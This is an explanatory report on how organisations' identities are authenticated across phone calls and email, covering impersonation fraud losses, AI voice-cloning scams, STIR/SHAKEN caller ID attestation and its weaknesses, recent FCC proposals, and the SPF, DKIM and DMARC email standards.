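# Authenticating institutional identity when AI agents and impostors speak for organisations

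## What it takes to prove that a message comes from an organisation

Authenticating institutional identity means checking that a phone call, text message, email or chat that carries an organisation's name really comes from that organisation. Banks, tax offices, toll agencies and companies contact people through channels that anyone can use, and fraudsters use those channels to impersonate them. Some organisations now also use AI agents on these channels. These are AI systems that hold conversations or take actions on someone's behalf with limited supervision. Phone companies, email providers, regulators and banks have built systems to distinguish real senders from impostors, mostly one channel at a time.

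Suppose a bank's customer answers a call that shows the bank's number. The caller knows the customer's name, warns that a thief is about to empty the account and asks the customer to move the money somewhere safe. Fake security alerts like this, often in a bank's name, start some of the costliest impersonation scams reported to the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). But banks also make real calls about suspicious payments, so a customer who hangs up on every such call may miss a real warning. The customer has to decide on the spot, with whatever evidence the phone provides.

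### Four separate questions

Whether to act on the call depends on four things, and most existing systems settle only one or two of them.

- Is the identifier genuine? An identifier is a phone number, email domain, sender name or agent name that stands for an organisation in a channel. Authentication is the check that a caller or message has the right to the identifier it shows.
- Does the identifier belong to the organisation that the caller names? A number can be the caller's own and still have nothing to do with the bank.
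- May this speaker make this request? This is authorisation, meaning what an authenticated party may do or say.
- Does the recipient notice the answer? Unless the phone network blocks a bad call outright, a check inside the network protects nobody until its result reaches the person holding the phone, in a form that person understands.

A yes to one of these questions implies little about the others. An email from a domain that merely resembles the bank's can pass authentication because the sender owns that domain. A real employee calling from the bank's number can ask for something the bank forbids its staff to request. A phone can display an accurate warning to a customer who is too frightened about their savings to read it.

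Phone and email systems mostly do not check what a speaker is authorised to do. This has been tolerable with human staff because a bank trains its employees, limits what their accounts can do and can dismiss them. The gap is more pressing with AI agents. A bank delegates a defined part of its authority to its agent, which might have permission to discuss a late payment but not to waive it. A customer cannot tell from a fluent conversation where that permission stops.

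### Spoofing and other impersonation

Spoofing means forging the number, address or sender name that the recipient sees. It is possible because the designers of the phone network, email and text messaging let the sending side fill in that field, much as anyone can write any return address on an envelope. Spoofing is only one means of impersonation, but official agencies don't always separate it clearly from the others. The FTC warns that texts about unpaid road tolls "might spoof real toll collection programs", which could mean that the texts forge the sender name or just that they mention a familiar brand. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) counts phishing and spoofing as one type of crime.

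Other impostors use a name or address that differs slightly from the real one, which involves no forgery in the technical sense. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes this tactic among people posing as members of the US government. The sender may be fully entitled to use the identifier on the screen, but the recipient misreads whose it is.

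Taken-over accounts are even harder to spot. When a fraudster uses a hacked mailbox, the message comes from the right server and from an address that belongs to the organisation named, and lacks only the organisation's authorisation. In April 2026 a jury in Toledo, Ohio, convicted three people over an email hacking scheme that took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims in 47 states and 19 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

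An impostor can also lie about who they work for without forging an identifier, for example by claiming to be from the FBI while using their own forum account. Between December 2023 and February 2025, the FBI (2025) received more than 100 reports of fraudsters posing as staff of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime. Almost all of them claimed to have recovered the victim's lost money or offered to help recover it, and some approached victims on social media or forums.

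A system that stopped all number spoofing would still leave much impersonation in place, and could push fraudsters towards other methods. A fall in spoofing is therefore weak evidence of a fall in fraud.

### Signatures, certificates and certification authorities

Most technical authentication systems rely on digital signatures. A digital signature is a value that someone makes with a secret key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A bank's software generates the two keys together, keeps the secret key *sk* inside the bank and publishes the public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the software computes a hash *h(m)*, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of *m* changes. It then computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *h(m)*) and sends *m* and *s* together. The recipient's software computes *h(m)* afresh and runs Verify(*pk*, *h(m)*, *s*), which returns yes or no. In a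 sound scheme, nobody who lacks *sk* can, in any practical amount of time, produce an *s* that passes, however many signed messages they have collected.

A yes shows that someone with access to *sk* signed exactly this *m*. It does not alone show when they signed it or for whom, so designers usually include the time and the intended recipient in *m*, which lets the recipient reject a copy of an old message. The signature covers only what is in *m*. For a phone call, the signed data can include the number and the time but not the conversation, because the signing happens before the caller speaks.

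The larger gap is that Verify needs the right *pk*, and anyone can generate a pair of keys and call it the bank's. A certificate closes this gap. It lists a public key, the name of its owner and an expiry date, and it is signed by a certification authority, a body that vouches that the key belongs to the named party. The recipient's software checks the bank's signature on the message with the key in the certificate, then checks the authority's signature on the certificate with the authority's own public key. The authority's key may itself need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a "root" authority whose key the maker of the browser, phone or network equipment installed in advance. Finally, the software checks that the certificate has not expired or been revoked. Revocation means withdrawing a certificate or credential before it expires, for example after a thief has copied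 the secret key.

How well this chain establishes whom an identifier belongs to depends on what the authority checked before it signed. For many website certificates, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, which a computer can do in seconds. A certificate that binds a key to a domain resembling a bank's can therefore be correct, because the applicant does control that domain. Other certificates require a check of the company's legal registration, but even this leaves some doubt, since companies in different places can lawfully share a name.

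The scheme can also fail in ways that no recipient can see. If an authority certifies an impostor by mistake, or a thief obtains the bank's secret key, the impostor's signatures pass every step until someone revokes the certificate. An ordinary certificate also contains only a name and a key, and doesn't state whether the holder may ask a customer to move money. An organisation that wants a machine to check authorisation has to put those permissions in a signed form too.

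### Reported losses

People filed more than a million reports of impostor scams with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025 and reported losing $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure. Business impostors took nearly $1 billion of that, up from $866 million in 2024, and those who posed as banks took the most. Government impostors took about $920 million, up from $789 million. The rest went to other impostors, such as romance scammers, whom no check on an organisation's identity would catch.

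The FBI also tracks government impersonation, and its figures nearly doubled while the FTC's loss figure rose by about 17%. Complaints to the FBI rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to MeriTalk (2026), a news site on government technology. The two agencies draw on different sets of complaints, and a change in where victims report could account for part of the difference, so neither series is a good measure of how fast the crime is growing. Both totals are probably far too low. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an FTC official, Greisman, says reported losses are just a fraction of actual ones, since many victims never report. The FTC also takes in reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some victims twice.

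Impersonation of companies is harder to find in the FBI's data because it is spread over several types of crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $2.1 billion in losses to fake technical or customer support and $3.0 billion to business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier, or take over a real mailbox, to make a business send money. For account takeover, where criminals often pose as a bank's staff or imitate its website, the report lists about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses. The FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support* (2025) reported more than 5,100 complaints and $262 million in losses by November 2025, so the FBI's complaint counts differ between publications.

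Phishing and spoofing together accounted for more complaints than any other type, 191,561, but only $216 million in losses. That is about $1,100 a complaint, compared with roughly $24,600 for government impersonation. These figures may well understate the harm done by forged identifiers, because a forged text that leads to a large transfer may be counted under the resulting fraud.

### What AI changes

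People have long relied on informal evidence of identity, such as whether an email reads like a bank's, whether a voice on the phone sounds right, or whether a stranger would go to this much trouble to deceive them. Generative AI makes all of this evidence weaker. The FBI describes chat generators that quickly produce official-sounding emails in an executive's style, and investment fraudsters who use AI to generate thousands of conversations, a different one for each target. Manipulated audio and video are decades old, as the FBI points out, but the tools are now widely available and the results are harder to detect. Long, fluent, personal conversations used to take so much work that they limited how many people one fraudster could target, and AI is loosening that limit.

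In its notice on impersonated officials, the FBI still advises people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but it acknowledges in the same sentence that a clone and the real person "can sound nearly identical", which makes listening a poor check. Cloning a voice does not give the caller the bank's secret key, so voice cloning has strengthened the case for checks that do not depend on how a message sounds.

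AI's share of the losses is much less certain. The FBI's annual report lists 22,364 complaints with AI-related information in 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to IC3. Investment scams make up $632 million of this. Government impersonation accounts for only 260 of the complaints and $7.1 million, less than 1% of all losses to government impostors. Business email compromise accounts for 135 complaints and $30 million, about 1% of all losses from that type of fraud.

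These counts depend on victims noticing the AI. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved, and a victim convinced by a clone would not report it as one. Some complainants may also suspect AI where there was none, but the total is more likely too low than too high. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete, because its rows add up to only about 13,500 complaints. The FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024, so the data cannot yet show a trend.

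Two cases show how the method works against well-informed people. The FBI says that since at least 2023, impostors have sent texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of White House and cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials. The targets include officials' relatives and acquaintances. The impostors ask almost at once to move to an encrypted messaging app, where a phone company's checks on the original number no longer apply. Some then ask for documents, introductions or money. In Italy in 2025, fraudsters who cloned a minister's voice persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The authorities later recovered the money.

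A far larger Italian theft came to light in September 2026. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, lost €95 million. The account rests on two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. In February, Fideuram's chairman received what looked like a WhatsApp message from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Callers then phoned, using the cloned voice of a senior partner at a well-known law firm. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon spotted irregularities, and the authorities recovered about €53 million, but some €36 million is still missing. il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reports cases at two other banks, of €24 million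 and €2 million.

The Fideuram loss alone is more than three times the total that the FBI recorded for AI-related business email compromise in 2025, so a few cases can dominate the annual figures. A signature would not have prevented the loss, because the order that reached the finance department came from the chairman and a signature on it would have been valid. The weak point was the request that preceded the order. For such requests, the FBI advises finding the person's number independently and calling it. At Fideuram, the fraudsters placed the confirming call themselves.

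## Caller ID signing: how it works and where it breaks

The number a phone displays is usually the only evidence of who is calling, and for decades phone companies passed that number along without checking it. In the United States, the main remedy is STIR/SHAKEN, the standards by which phone companies sign and check caller ID on internet-based networks. Under the TRACED Act, a 2019 law against illegal robocalls (automated or prerecorded calls), most phone companies had to adopt it by June 2021. The signatures now work much as their designers intended, but a large share of illegal calls also carry them.

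The fullest recent account of the problem is *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, a May 2026 notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US phone regulator. The notice proposes new signing rules and collects the evidence for them, much of it from companies and trade groups with a stake in the outcome.

### One call from end to end

Suppose a bank calls a customer about a suspicious payment. The bank's phone system sends the call, along with the number the customer should see, to the bank's phone company, known as the originating provider. A business may lawfully show its main number on calls it makes from another line, so a mismatch between the line and the number shown does not by itself prove fraud.

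The originating provider then gives the call an attestation of A, B or C, depending on how well it knows the bank and the bank's right to use that number. Its software puts the attestation, the caller's number, the number called and the time into a short record, called a PASSporT, and signs it with the provider's secret key. The signed record and the web address of the provider's certificate go into the "Identity header", a field in the message that sets up the call. The header travels with the call through any networks in between.

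When the call arrives, the customer's phone company fetches the certificate, checks it and the signature, and compares the number in the record with the number on the call. If everything matches, the company knows which provider signed the call and can use the result to help decide whether to connect, label or block it.

The originating provider signs this information without encrypting it, so any network on the route can read it. The FCC incorrectly describes the provider as "encrypting" the information and the receiving company as decrypting it.

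A phone company signs the call, so the certificate names the bank's provider, not the bank. The signature covers a phone number and the provider's claim about its customer. The basic record has no field for the bank's name or the purpose of the call, and it doesn't show whether the caller is honest. Displaying a verified name on the phone screen requires an extension.

To sign calls, a provider needs a certificate from one of 11 approved certification authorities. To get the certificate, it first needs a credential from iconectiv, which administers the system under the policies of an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority. An applicant must have a current revenue form on file with the FCC, a company code and a listing in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe what they do about illegal calls. In the FCC's view, these conditions do not test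 whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

### The criteria for A, B and C

The choice of attestation depends on three conditions:

1. The provider is responsible for the origination of the call onto the internet-based network.
2. It has a direct, authenticated relationship with its customer and can identify the customer.
3. It has established a verified association between the customer and the phone number used for the call.

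A provider may give an A ("full") attestation only when all three criteria hold. It may give a B ("partial") attestation when only the first two hold. It must give a C ("gateway") attestation when it has no relationship with the call's originator, such as when the call comes from a foreign network. The standards also permit a C when a provider cannot meet the criteria for an A or a B.

The provider claims to know that the caller has not spoofed the number only when it gives the call an A. A lower level means that the provider doesn't know enough to make this claim, and many honest calls get one. If a bank gets its numbers from one phone company and places its calls through another, the second company knows the bank but doesn't know directly whether it has a right to the numbers, so it normally gives the calls a B.

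A correct A-level attestation does not rule out impersonation either, since an impostor calling from their own number can meet all three conditions. But if A-level attestations were reliable, they would still help a customer who has the bank's real number saved in their phone, because they would tie the call to a number the customer already knows.

### False and misleading attestations

The best-known failure is that of Lingo Telecom, a US phone company that gave an A attestation to 3,978 robocalls that used a spoofed number and a cloned voice of Joe Biden, then president. In an August 2024 order, the FCC found that Lingo had simply relied on its customer's certification that the customer had a verified association with the numbers it used. Checking the signatures at the receiving end could not have caught this, because they were valid signatures from Lingo on a false statement about its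 customer.

It is harder to say how often this happens. The most prominent figure in the FCC's notice, that 48% of illegal calls carry an A, comes from Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services and argues that trust in phone companies' own attestations has failed. The notice doesn't give Numeracle's sample size or its definition of an illegal call. An A on an illegal call can also be correct, because a telemarketer that calls from its own number without the consent the law requires still qualifies for one. The 48% is therefore a poor measure of how often providers break the signing rules. It is closer to what a recipient needs to know, which is how often bad calls carry an A.

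An American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers found that more than half had an A or B attestation. An A is always wrong on such a call, but a B may be within the rules because the provider giving it does not vouch for the number. The combined figure does not separate the two. The association's members are among the companies whose numbers fraudsters spoof, and it has pressed for stricter attestation. Its magazine, the ABA Banking Journal (2026), describes the FCC's notice as a proposal that the association backed.

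Transaction Network Services (TNS), which sells call analytics to phone companies, looked at calls from invalid numbers. Nobody can have a right to an invalid number, so here too an A is always wrong. In the first half of 2025, certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their invalid-number calls, and smaller carriers gave one to 57% of theirs. These percentages cover only invalid-number calls, not all traffic. The 57% suggests that many smaller carriers give an A without looking up the number, since even a basic check should catch an invalid one.

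Some providers seem to give an A to everything. TransNexus, a company that sells signing and robocall-blocking software, ranks providers each month by the share of their signed calls that it identifies as robocalls. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports that the ten providers with the highest shares gave an A to 98.6% of the calls they signed and a B to none. The share given an A was 89.4% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). The providers with the highest robocall rates are unlikely to have near-perfect knowledge of their customers' numbers.

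### How much an A is worth

Numeracle's figure allows a rough calculation of what a phone company, or its customer, learns from an A. Suppose that nine in ten incoming calls are lawful, so the odds that a call is lawful are 9 to 1. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 80% of lawful calls carry an A, against 48% of illegal ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two rates:

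9 × (0.80 / 0.48) = 15

An A-level attestation raises the odds that a call is lawful from 9 to 1 to only 15 to 1. In a batch of 1,000 calls, 720 of the 900 lawful calls and 48 of the 100 illegal ones have an A. So 48 of the 768 calls with an A are illegal, or about one in 16, compared with one in ten of all calls.

Nearly all the potential value of an A lies in keeping it off illegal calls. Cutting the share of illegal calls with an A from 48% to 5%, with lawful calls still at 80%, would raise the odds that a call with an A is lawful to 144 to 1. More signing by honest companies would not help much. Even if every lawful call had an A, the odds would reach only about 19 to 1 if the rate for illegal calls stayed at 48%.

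The 80% is high for the current network. In TransNexus' July data, only 33.7% of all calls arrived with an A. If this figure and Numeracle's 48% described the same calls, a call with an A would be more likely to be illegal than one without. That probably means the two samples don't match, perhaps because Numeracle counted only signed calls.

TransNexus' figures allow a comparison from a single source. Robocalls were 3.5% of all calls and 1.7% of calls with an A, so the odds that a call was not a robocall rose from about 28 to 1 to about 58 to 1. An A therefore roughly doubled the odds, a slightly better result than in the worked example. This comparison also has weaknesses, because some robocalls are lawful and a fraudster who dials by hand and poses as the bank is not making a robocall. If TransNexus' software uses the attestation to label calls, the result is also partly circular.

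### Calls that arrive unsigned

Many calls arrive with no signature to check. TNS (2026) found that about 85% of inter-carrier traffic from the seven largest US carriers was signed in mid-2026, almost the same as a year earlier. Other carriers signed around 20% of their traffic, which TNS attributes to the cost of moving to internet-based networks. TNS also reports that in 2025, 93% of signed traffic between the largest carriers had A-level attestation, while only 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers was signed.

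Some calls arrive unsigned because a small company didn't sign them, but others lose their signature on the way. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that set up calls with internet protocols, and the signalling on older networks has no room for the Identity header. A call that starts and ends on modern networks therefore arrives unsigned if it crosses an older one in between. The Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* calls this a leading cause of unsigned calls. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* summarises what companies and groups told the FCC for its latest review. Eight filers mention the older networks, and five mention improper A-level attestations.

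The share of calls that arrive signed is rising. TransNexus measured 38.0% in September 2025, an 18-month low, and 54.3% in July 2026, the highest since its series began in 2021. The A, B and C shares for July add up to 48%, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. These numbers come from the phone companies that use TransNexus' products, so they may not represent the whole country.

Close to half of all calls arrive unsigned, so a phone company that treated a missing signature as a sign of fraud would block many ordinary calls. US rules have required operators of older networks to take only "reasonable measures" towards a solution. In 2025 the FCC proposed giving them two years to upgrade or adopt a substitute that works on old equipment. The FCC is also concerned that some providers deliberately route calls over older networks so that the authentication information never arrives.

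### Why providers get attestations wrong

Some attestations are wrong because the signing company can't know enough about the call. This can happen when a bank gets its numbers from one company and its calling service from another, and also when a business buys phone service from a reseller. Many businesses do this. The reseller has no network of its own and buys capacity from a larger company, sometimes through several layers. The company that signs the call then knows the reseller but has never dealt with the caller. It can identify its own customer, as the second condition requires, without knowing whose call it is.

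The standards leave each provider to set its own policy on what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, and warn only that the provider's reputation may depend on how rigorous it is. The FCC believes that some providers interpret this right too broadly. The industry's documents also seem to conflict on the lowest attestation level, C. The standards permit a C when a provider cannot meet the criteria for an A or a B, but guidance from the governance authority gives a C from an originating provider as an example of an improper attestation.

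Phone companies also have a financial incentive to assign calls too high a level. Numeracle told the FCC that originating carriers "are compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". A provider that asks hard questions may lose the customer to one that doesn't, and an A rating makes a call more likely to get through. ZipDX, a conferencing company that analyses illegal calls, has given the FCC evidence that providers may also assign too low a level when they want a call to attract less scrutiny.

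The FCC has no settled view of what mainly causes improper attestations. In one paragraph of its notice it calls a lack of specificity about permissible practices the "primary cause", and in the next it says the "main driver" is the presence of bad providers. Clearer rules will help companies that are confused but make little difference to dishonest ones, so the two causes call for different remedies.

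There is evidence for both. TNS's 57% figure covers smaller carriers as a group, and looks more like widespread carelessness than a conspiracy. But ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 for 90%, out of more than 10,000 companies in the FCC's database. If illegal calls are this concentrated, removing a few dozen companies might do more than rewriting the criteria for everyone, at least until the same people set up new companies.

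Unreliable attestations help fraudsters, who can get an A through a careless provider, but they can also harm honest callers. Convo, which provides phone calls through sign-language interpreters, fears that its users' calls may get a C and that phone companies will block them or mark them as spam. A bank faces a milder version of this risk if its calls get a B because of how it buys its phone service.

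### What signing does achieve

Signing has clearer benefits that call recipients don't see. The FCC, citing its second triennial report to Congress of December 2025, says signing supports efforts to trace illegal calls and supplies information to call filters.

Tracing a call over unsigned networks is slow because investigators have to ask each company who passed it the call. A signature identifies the company that vouched for the call at the start. This works even if the attestation is false, because a provider that gives a spoofed call an A-level attestation has still signed it. The Industry Traceback Group, the private body that traces suspected illegal calls under FCC oversight, uses these signatures along with filings in the Robocall Mitigation Database.

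A recent rule makes the name on the signature more useful. Some providers hire another company to do the technical work of signing, and the certificate could previously belong to that company. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) requires providers to decide the attestation themselves and to have their calls signed with their own certificates. The rule took effect on 18 September 2025. It led to an influx of small providers seeking authorisation, according to ATIS (2026), the standards body that hosts the governance authority. Part of the growth in the number of authorised signers may therefore reflect this rule rather than new signing of previously unsigned calls.

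Tracing stops calls only if someone acts on the result. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy group, told the FCC that companies further along the route kept carrying calls from a provider called SK Teleco after repeated traces had identified it to them as a source of scam robocalls. The governance authority can withdraw a provider's right to sign, but has rarely done so for false attestations.

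Attestation levels are still somewhat useful to call filters, despite the misuse. In TransNexus' July data, robocalls were 8.7% of calls with a C, 5.2% of those with a B and 1.7% of those with an A. A filter can combine the attestation level with other evidence, such as how many calls a number makes in an hour. But false attestations can lead filters to pass bad calls and block good ones.

Call filters can do better by considering each signer's record, as TransNexus recommends, and giving less weight to an A from a provider with a history of robocalls than to one from a careful provider. TransNexus sells products of this kind, but its reasoning is sound, because the signature reliably identifies the signer even though the accuracy of the letter depends on the signer's honesty. The drawback is that each phone company makes this judgement in private software that neither the bank nor its customer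 can inspect.

None of this shows that signing has reduced impersonation. The FCC's first triennial report, in 2022, found STIR/SHAKEN effective at its technical task of authenticating caller ID information, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. When the FCC prepared the second report, it asked whether it should also consider the effect on illegally spoofed calls or on illegal robocalls in general, according to the law firm Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). A fair estimate of that effect would need to separate signing from call blocking, enforcement and changes in fraudsters' habits over the same years, which the attestation figures do not do.

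### The FCC's proposals of May 2026

The FCC voted 3–0 on 20 May 2026 to propose changes at several points along the route of a call. The most far-reaching change would make every phone company investigate the companies that send it calls. The current rule requires "reasonable and effective steps" against a high volume of illegal traffic, but lets each company choose those steps. Under the proposal, a company would have to collect information about each provider that sends it calls, including its legal name, a real place of business, everyone who owns 10% or more of it, and any criminal or regulatory investigations in the past five years. The company would then have to verify the information, review the provider's compliance with FCC rules, monitor its traffic and cut off likely sources of illegal calls.

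The FCC proposes to write the three attestation levels and their criteria into its own rules, and to specify what counts as a verified association between a customer and a number. A provider could rely on having itself assigned the number to the customer. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which is essentially what Lingo accepted, would no longer be enough. Providers could not knowingly give a level that is too high or too low, or require customers to buy another product to get a better attestation.

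When a caller's number comes from a company other than the provider signing the call, the FCC favours "delegate certificates". The company that assigned the number issues a certificate showing that the holder may use it, and the holder presents this to the signing provider. The FCC proposes to accept this method for phone companies such as resellers, and asks whether other businesses should be able to use it too. At present, a bank's claim to a number depends on what its phone company knows or is willing to assert. With a delegate certificate, the bank could prove its right to the number to any provider it uses, and its calls could get A-level attestation through each of them.

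The remaining proposals deal with missing signatures. Companies that serve callers directly, including resellers, would have to decide the attestation for their calls, since they know the callers best. Providers could no longer accept unsigned calls over internet-based connections. Companies in the middle of the route would have to sign any unsigned call that reaches them from an older network. They have usually never dealt with the caller, so they could give only a C attestation, and the new signature would not recover the lost information about the caller.

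These measures would probably have caught the Lingo calls, if Lingo had followed them. They would do less about a provider that assigns its own numbers to fraudsters it has "verified", since those calls would meet the criteria for A-level attestation. The FCC relies on upstream checks for that case, but Numeracle doubts that any know-your-customer rule will work while the companies doing the checking earn money from the calls. The National Consumer Law Center would instead require every provider on the route to know its traffic and block calls of unknown legality.

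Privacy is a further objection, mainly to a companion proposal from April 2026 that would require phone companies to collect and keep each new and renewing customer's name, physical address, government identification number and alternate phone number. Bode (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, reports that 16 groups oppose the plan on privacy grounds. Techdirt is openly hostile to the present FCC, but the concern has substance, since people with good reason to keep a phone number separate from their identity would lose that option. In its May notice, the FCC itself accepts that collecting sensitive data without safeguards could create new risks.

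As of early December 2026, the FCC does not appear to have adopted the May proposals. In July, its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) still described them as proposals and added further ideas for keeping bad providers out of the database. In September, the FCC asked for comments on a public scorecard that would rate phone companies on how well they protect people from illegal robocalls, according to Keith's *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (2026). Even if the FCC adopted the upstream checks now, they would take effect no sooner than 12 months after publication.

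The FCC has meanwhile used its existing powers. On 2 September it removed 14 companies from the database for breaking its robocall rules and gave US phone companies two days to start blocking their calls (FCC, 2026). On 19 November it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). New rules also require internet phone companies to make national-security certifications before they can get numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). These rules restrict who can obtain numbers, but each provider still decides what evidence is enough for an A.

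## Email sender verification: SPF, DKIM and DMARC

SPF, DKIM and DMARC are three standards for checking whether an email comes from the domain it claims. The domain's owner publishes records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory of internet names, and the recipient's email provider checks incoming messages against them. On the phone network, by contrast, the caller's phone company decides how far to vouch for the number on the screen. A bank that uses all three email standards can keep most forgeries of its exact domain out of inboxes. The owners of most popular domains do not yet ask for that much protection, and impostors can still use other addresses.

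### Two "from" addresses

An email has two sender addresses, much as a letter can have a return address on the envelope and a letterhead inside. The sending server gives the envelope address to the receiving server at delivery, and servers return undeliverable mail to it. The other address is in the "From" line that the reader sees.

Basic email does not require the domain on the envelope to match the domain the reader sees, and many mismatches are legitimate. For example, if a bank hires a company to send its newsletter, the envelope may carry the company's domain so that undeliverable copies go back to the company, while the reader sees the bank's domain.

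### What SPF and DKIM check

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain owner publish a list of permitted sending servers in DNS. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope address and checks whether the delivering server is on it. SPF does not check the From line, so a pass does not verify the address that the reader sees.

The reliability of an SPF check also depends on the domain owner's list of permitted servers. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current DMARC standard, note that many owners have published extremely broad lists because receivers used to enforce SPF loosely. If a list covers a large shared network, strangers on that network may pass the check. The standard's working group debated dropping SPF from DMARC but could not agree.

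With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs the body and some header lines, including the From line, and names the signing domain. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key from DNS and checks the signature. But a valid signature can come from any domain, including a fraudster's own.

DKIM uses no certification authority, because whoever controls a domain's DNS records can publish a key there. DMARC's designers considered adding S/MIME, which signs mail with certificates, but decided against it partly because distributing the keys was too hard. But an attacker who can forge DNS replies can make genuine mail look forged, or forged mail look genuine. Signing the DNS records reduces this risk.

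### Why the domains have to match

DMARC connects these checks to the address that the reader sees. A message passes if at least one of these conditions holds:

- SPF passes, and the envelope domain matches the domain in the From line.
- DKIM passes, and the signing domain matches the domain in the From line.

Without the matching requirement, DMARC would stop almost no fraudsters. They could pass SPF by publishing a list for their own domain, or pass DKIM by signing with their own key, and still put the bank's domain in the From line.

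By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organisational domain, as news.bank.example and bank.example do. An owner can instead require them to be identical, but Herr and Levine report that nearly all owners have found the looser rule sufficient. Under the looser rule, anyone who gains control of the DNS records for one of the bank's subdomains may be able to send mail that passes as coming from any of the bank's domains.

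DMARC checks only the domain in the sender's address, not the part before the @ sign. Mail that an AI agent sends from a bank's domain therefore gets the same DMARC pass as mail from the bank's chief executive.

### A message that passes SPF and fails DMARC

Suppose a message shows alerts@bank.example in the From line, but its envelope address is at mailer.example. It has no DKIM signature. The receiving server works through the checks as follows:

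1. It looks up the SPF list for mailer.example and finds the delivering server on it, so SPF passes.
2. It takes bank.example from the From line and finds the bank's DMARC record in DNS.
3. It compares the two domains. They do not share an organisational domain, so the SPF pass does not count.
4. It finds no DKIM signature from bank.example either, so the message fails DMARC.

The bank's DMARC record also contains a policy for messages that fail:

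| Policy | What the bank tells receivers | Usual outcome for this message |
|---|---|---|
| none | It has no preference | Normal handling: the message may reach the inbox unless a spam filter catches it |
| quarantine | Such mail is suspicious | The message goes to the spam folder |
| reject | Such mail is not a valid use of the domain | The receiving server refuses the message, or sends it to spam |

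The message in this example could be a fraud or the bank's own newsletter, sent by a supplier that nobody set up properly. DMARC gives the same result for both. Domain owners therefore usually start with a policy of none and ask receivers for reports, which list the servers that sent mail under the domain and whether that mail passed. The bank can then find its forgotten suppliers, have them sign as bank.example and tighten the policy. This can take many months.

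### Forwarded mail

Forwarding can also make legitimate mail fail authentication checks. Herr and Levine give the example of a bank customer who registers a university alumni address that forwards to another mailbox. The final server receives the bank's message from the university's server, which is not on the bank's list of authorised servers, so SPF will most likely fail. The DKIM signature generally survives forwarding, so the DMARC standard forbids domains with a reject policy from relying on SPF alone.

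Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often edit messages, such as by adding a footer, which breaks the signature. If the members' email providers then reject the message, the list software may treat the members' addresses as invalid and unsubscribe them. To avoid this, list operators have started replacing the author's address in the From line with one that passes the check, often the list's own. The mail gets through, but readers no longer see the author's real address in that line. Developers have spent a decade on technical fixes, but none is widely used.

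Because of these problems, the standard tells receivers not to reject a message solely because the domain's policy is reject. If they have no other evidence, they should treat the message as if the policy were quarantine. Herr and Levine doubt that this advice will change much, since few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail. A bank that publishes a reject policy therefore cannot be sure how a particular provider will handle a forgery or a genuine message that took an unusual route.

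### How many domains ask for protection

The most detailed recent measurement is *From Matrix to Metrics*, which Länge, Ballreich and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany presented in February 2026. They scanned the DMARC records of 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. On the first day, 55.0% of the domains had a valid record.

A valid record can still do very little, so the researchers sorted the records into eight classes, based on four levels of protection for the recipient and whether the owner had asked for reports. The level of protection depends on the policy for the main domain, the policy for its subdomains, and the percentage of failing messages to which the policy applies. The table gives each class's share of valid records on 1 April 2025.

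| Protection for the recipient | Settings | A: no reports | B: reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: none | Either policy is none, or the percentage is 0 and neither policy is reject | 15.5% | 35.7% |
| 2: inconsistent | Both policies are at least quarantine but not both reject, and the percentage is 1–99 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 3: failing mail marked as spam | As in level 2 but at 100%, or both policies are reject at less than 100% | 3.3% | 17.0% |
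| 4: failing mail rejected | Both policies are reject, at 100% | 2.9% | 23.8% |

Of the valid records, 51.2% gave recipients no protection. Some of their owners may have been starting a sensible rollout, since Länge and colleagues recommend beginning in class 1B and moving to 4B. But only about 11% of the 19,625 domains in class 1B in April had moved to 3B (1,257) or 4B (968) by December. Class 1A is harder to justify, since it provides neither protection nor information.

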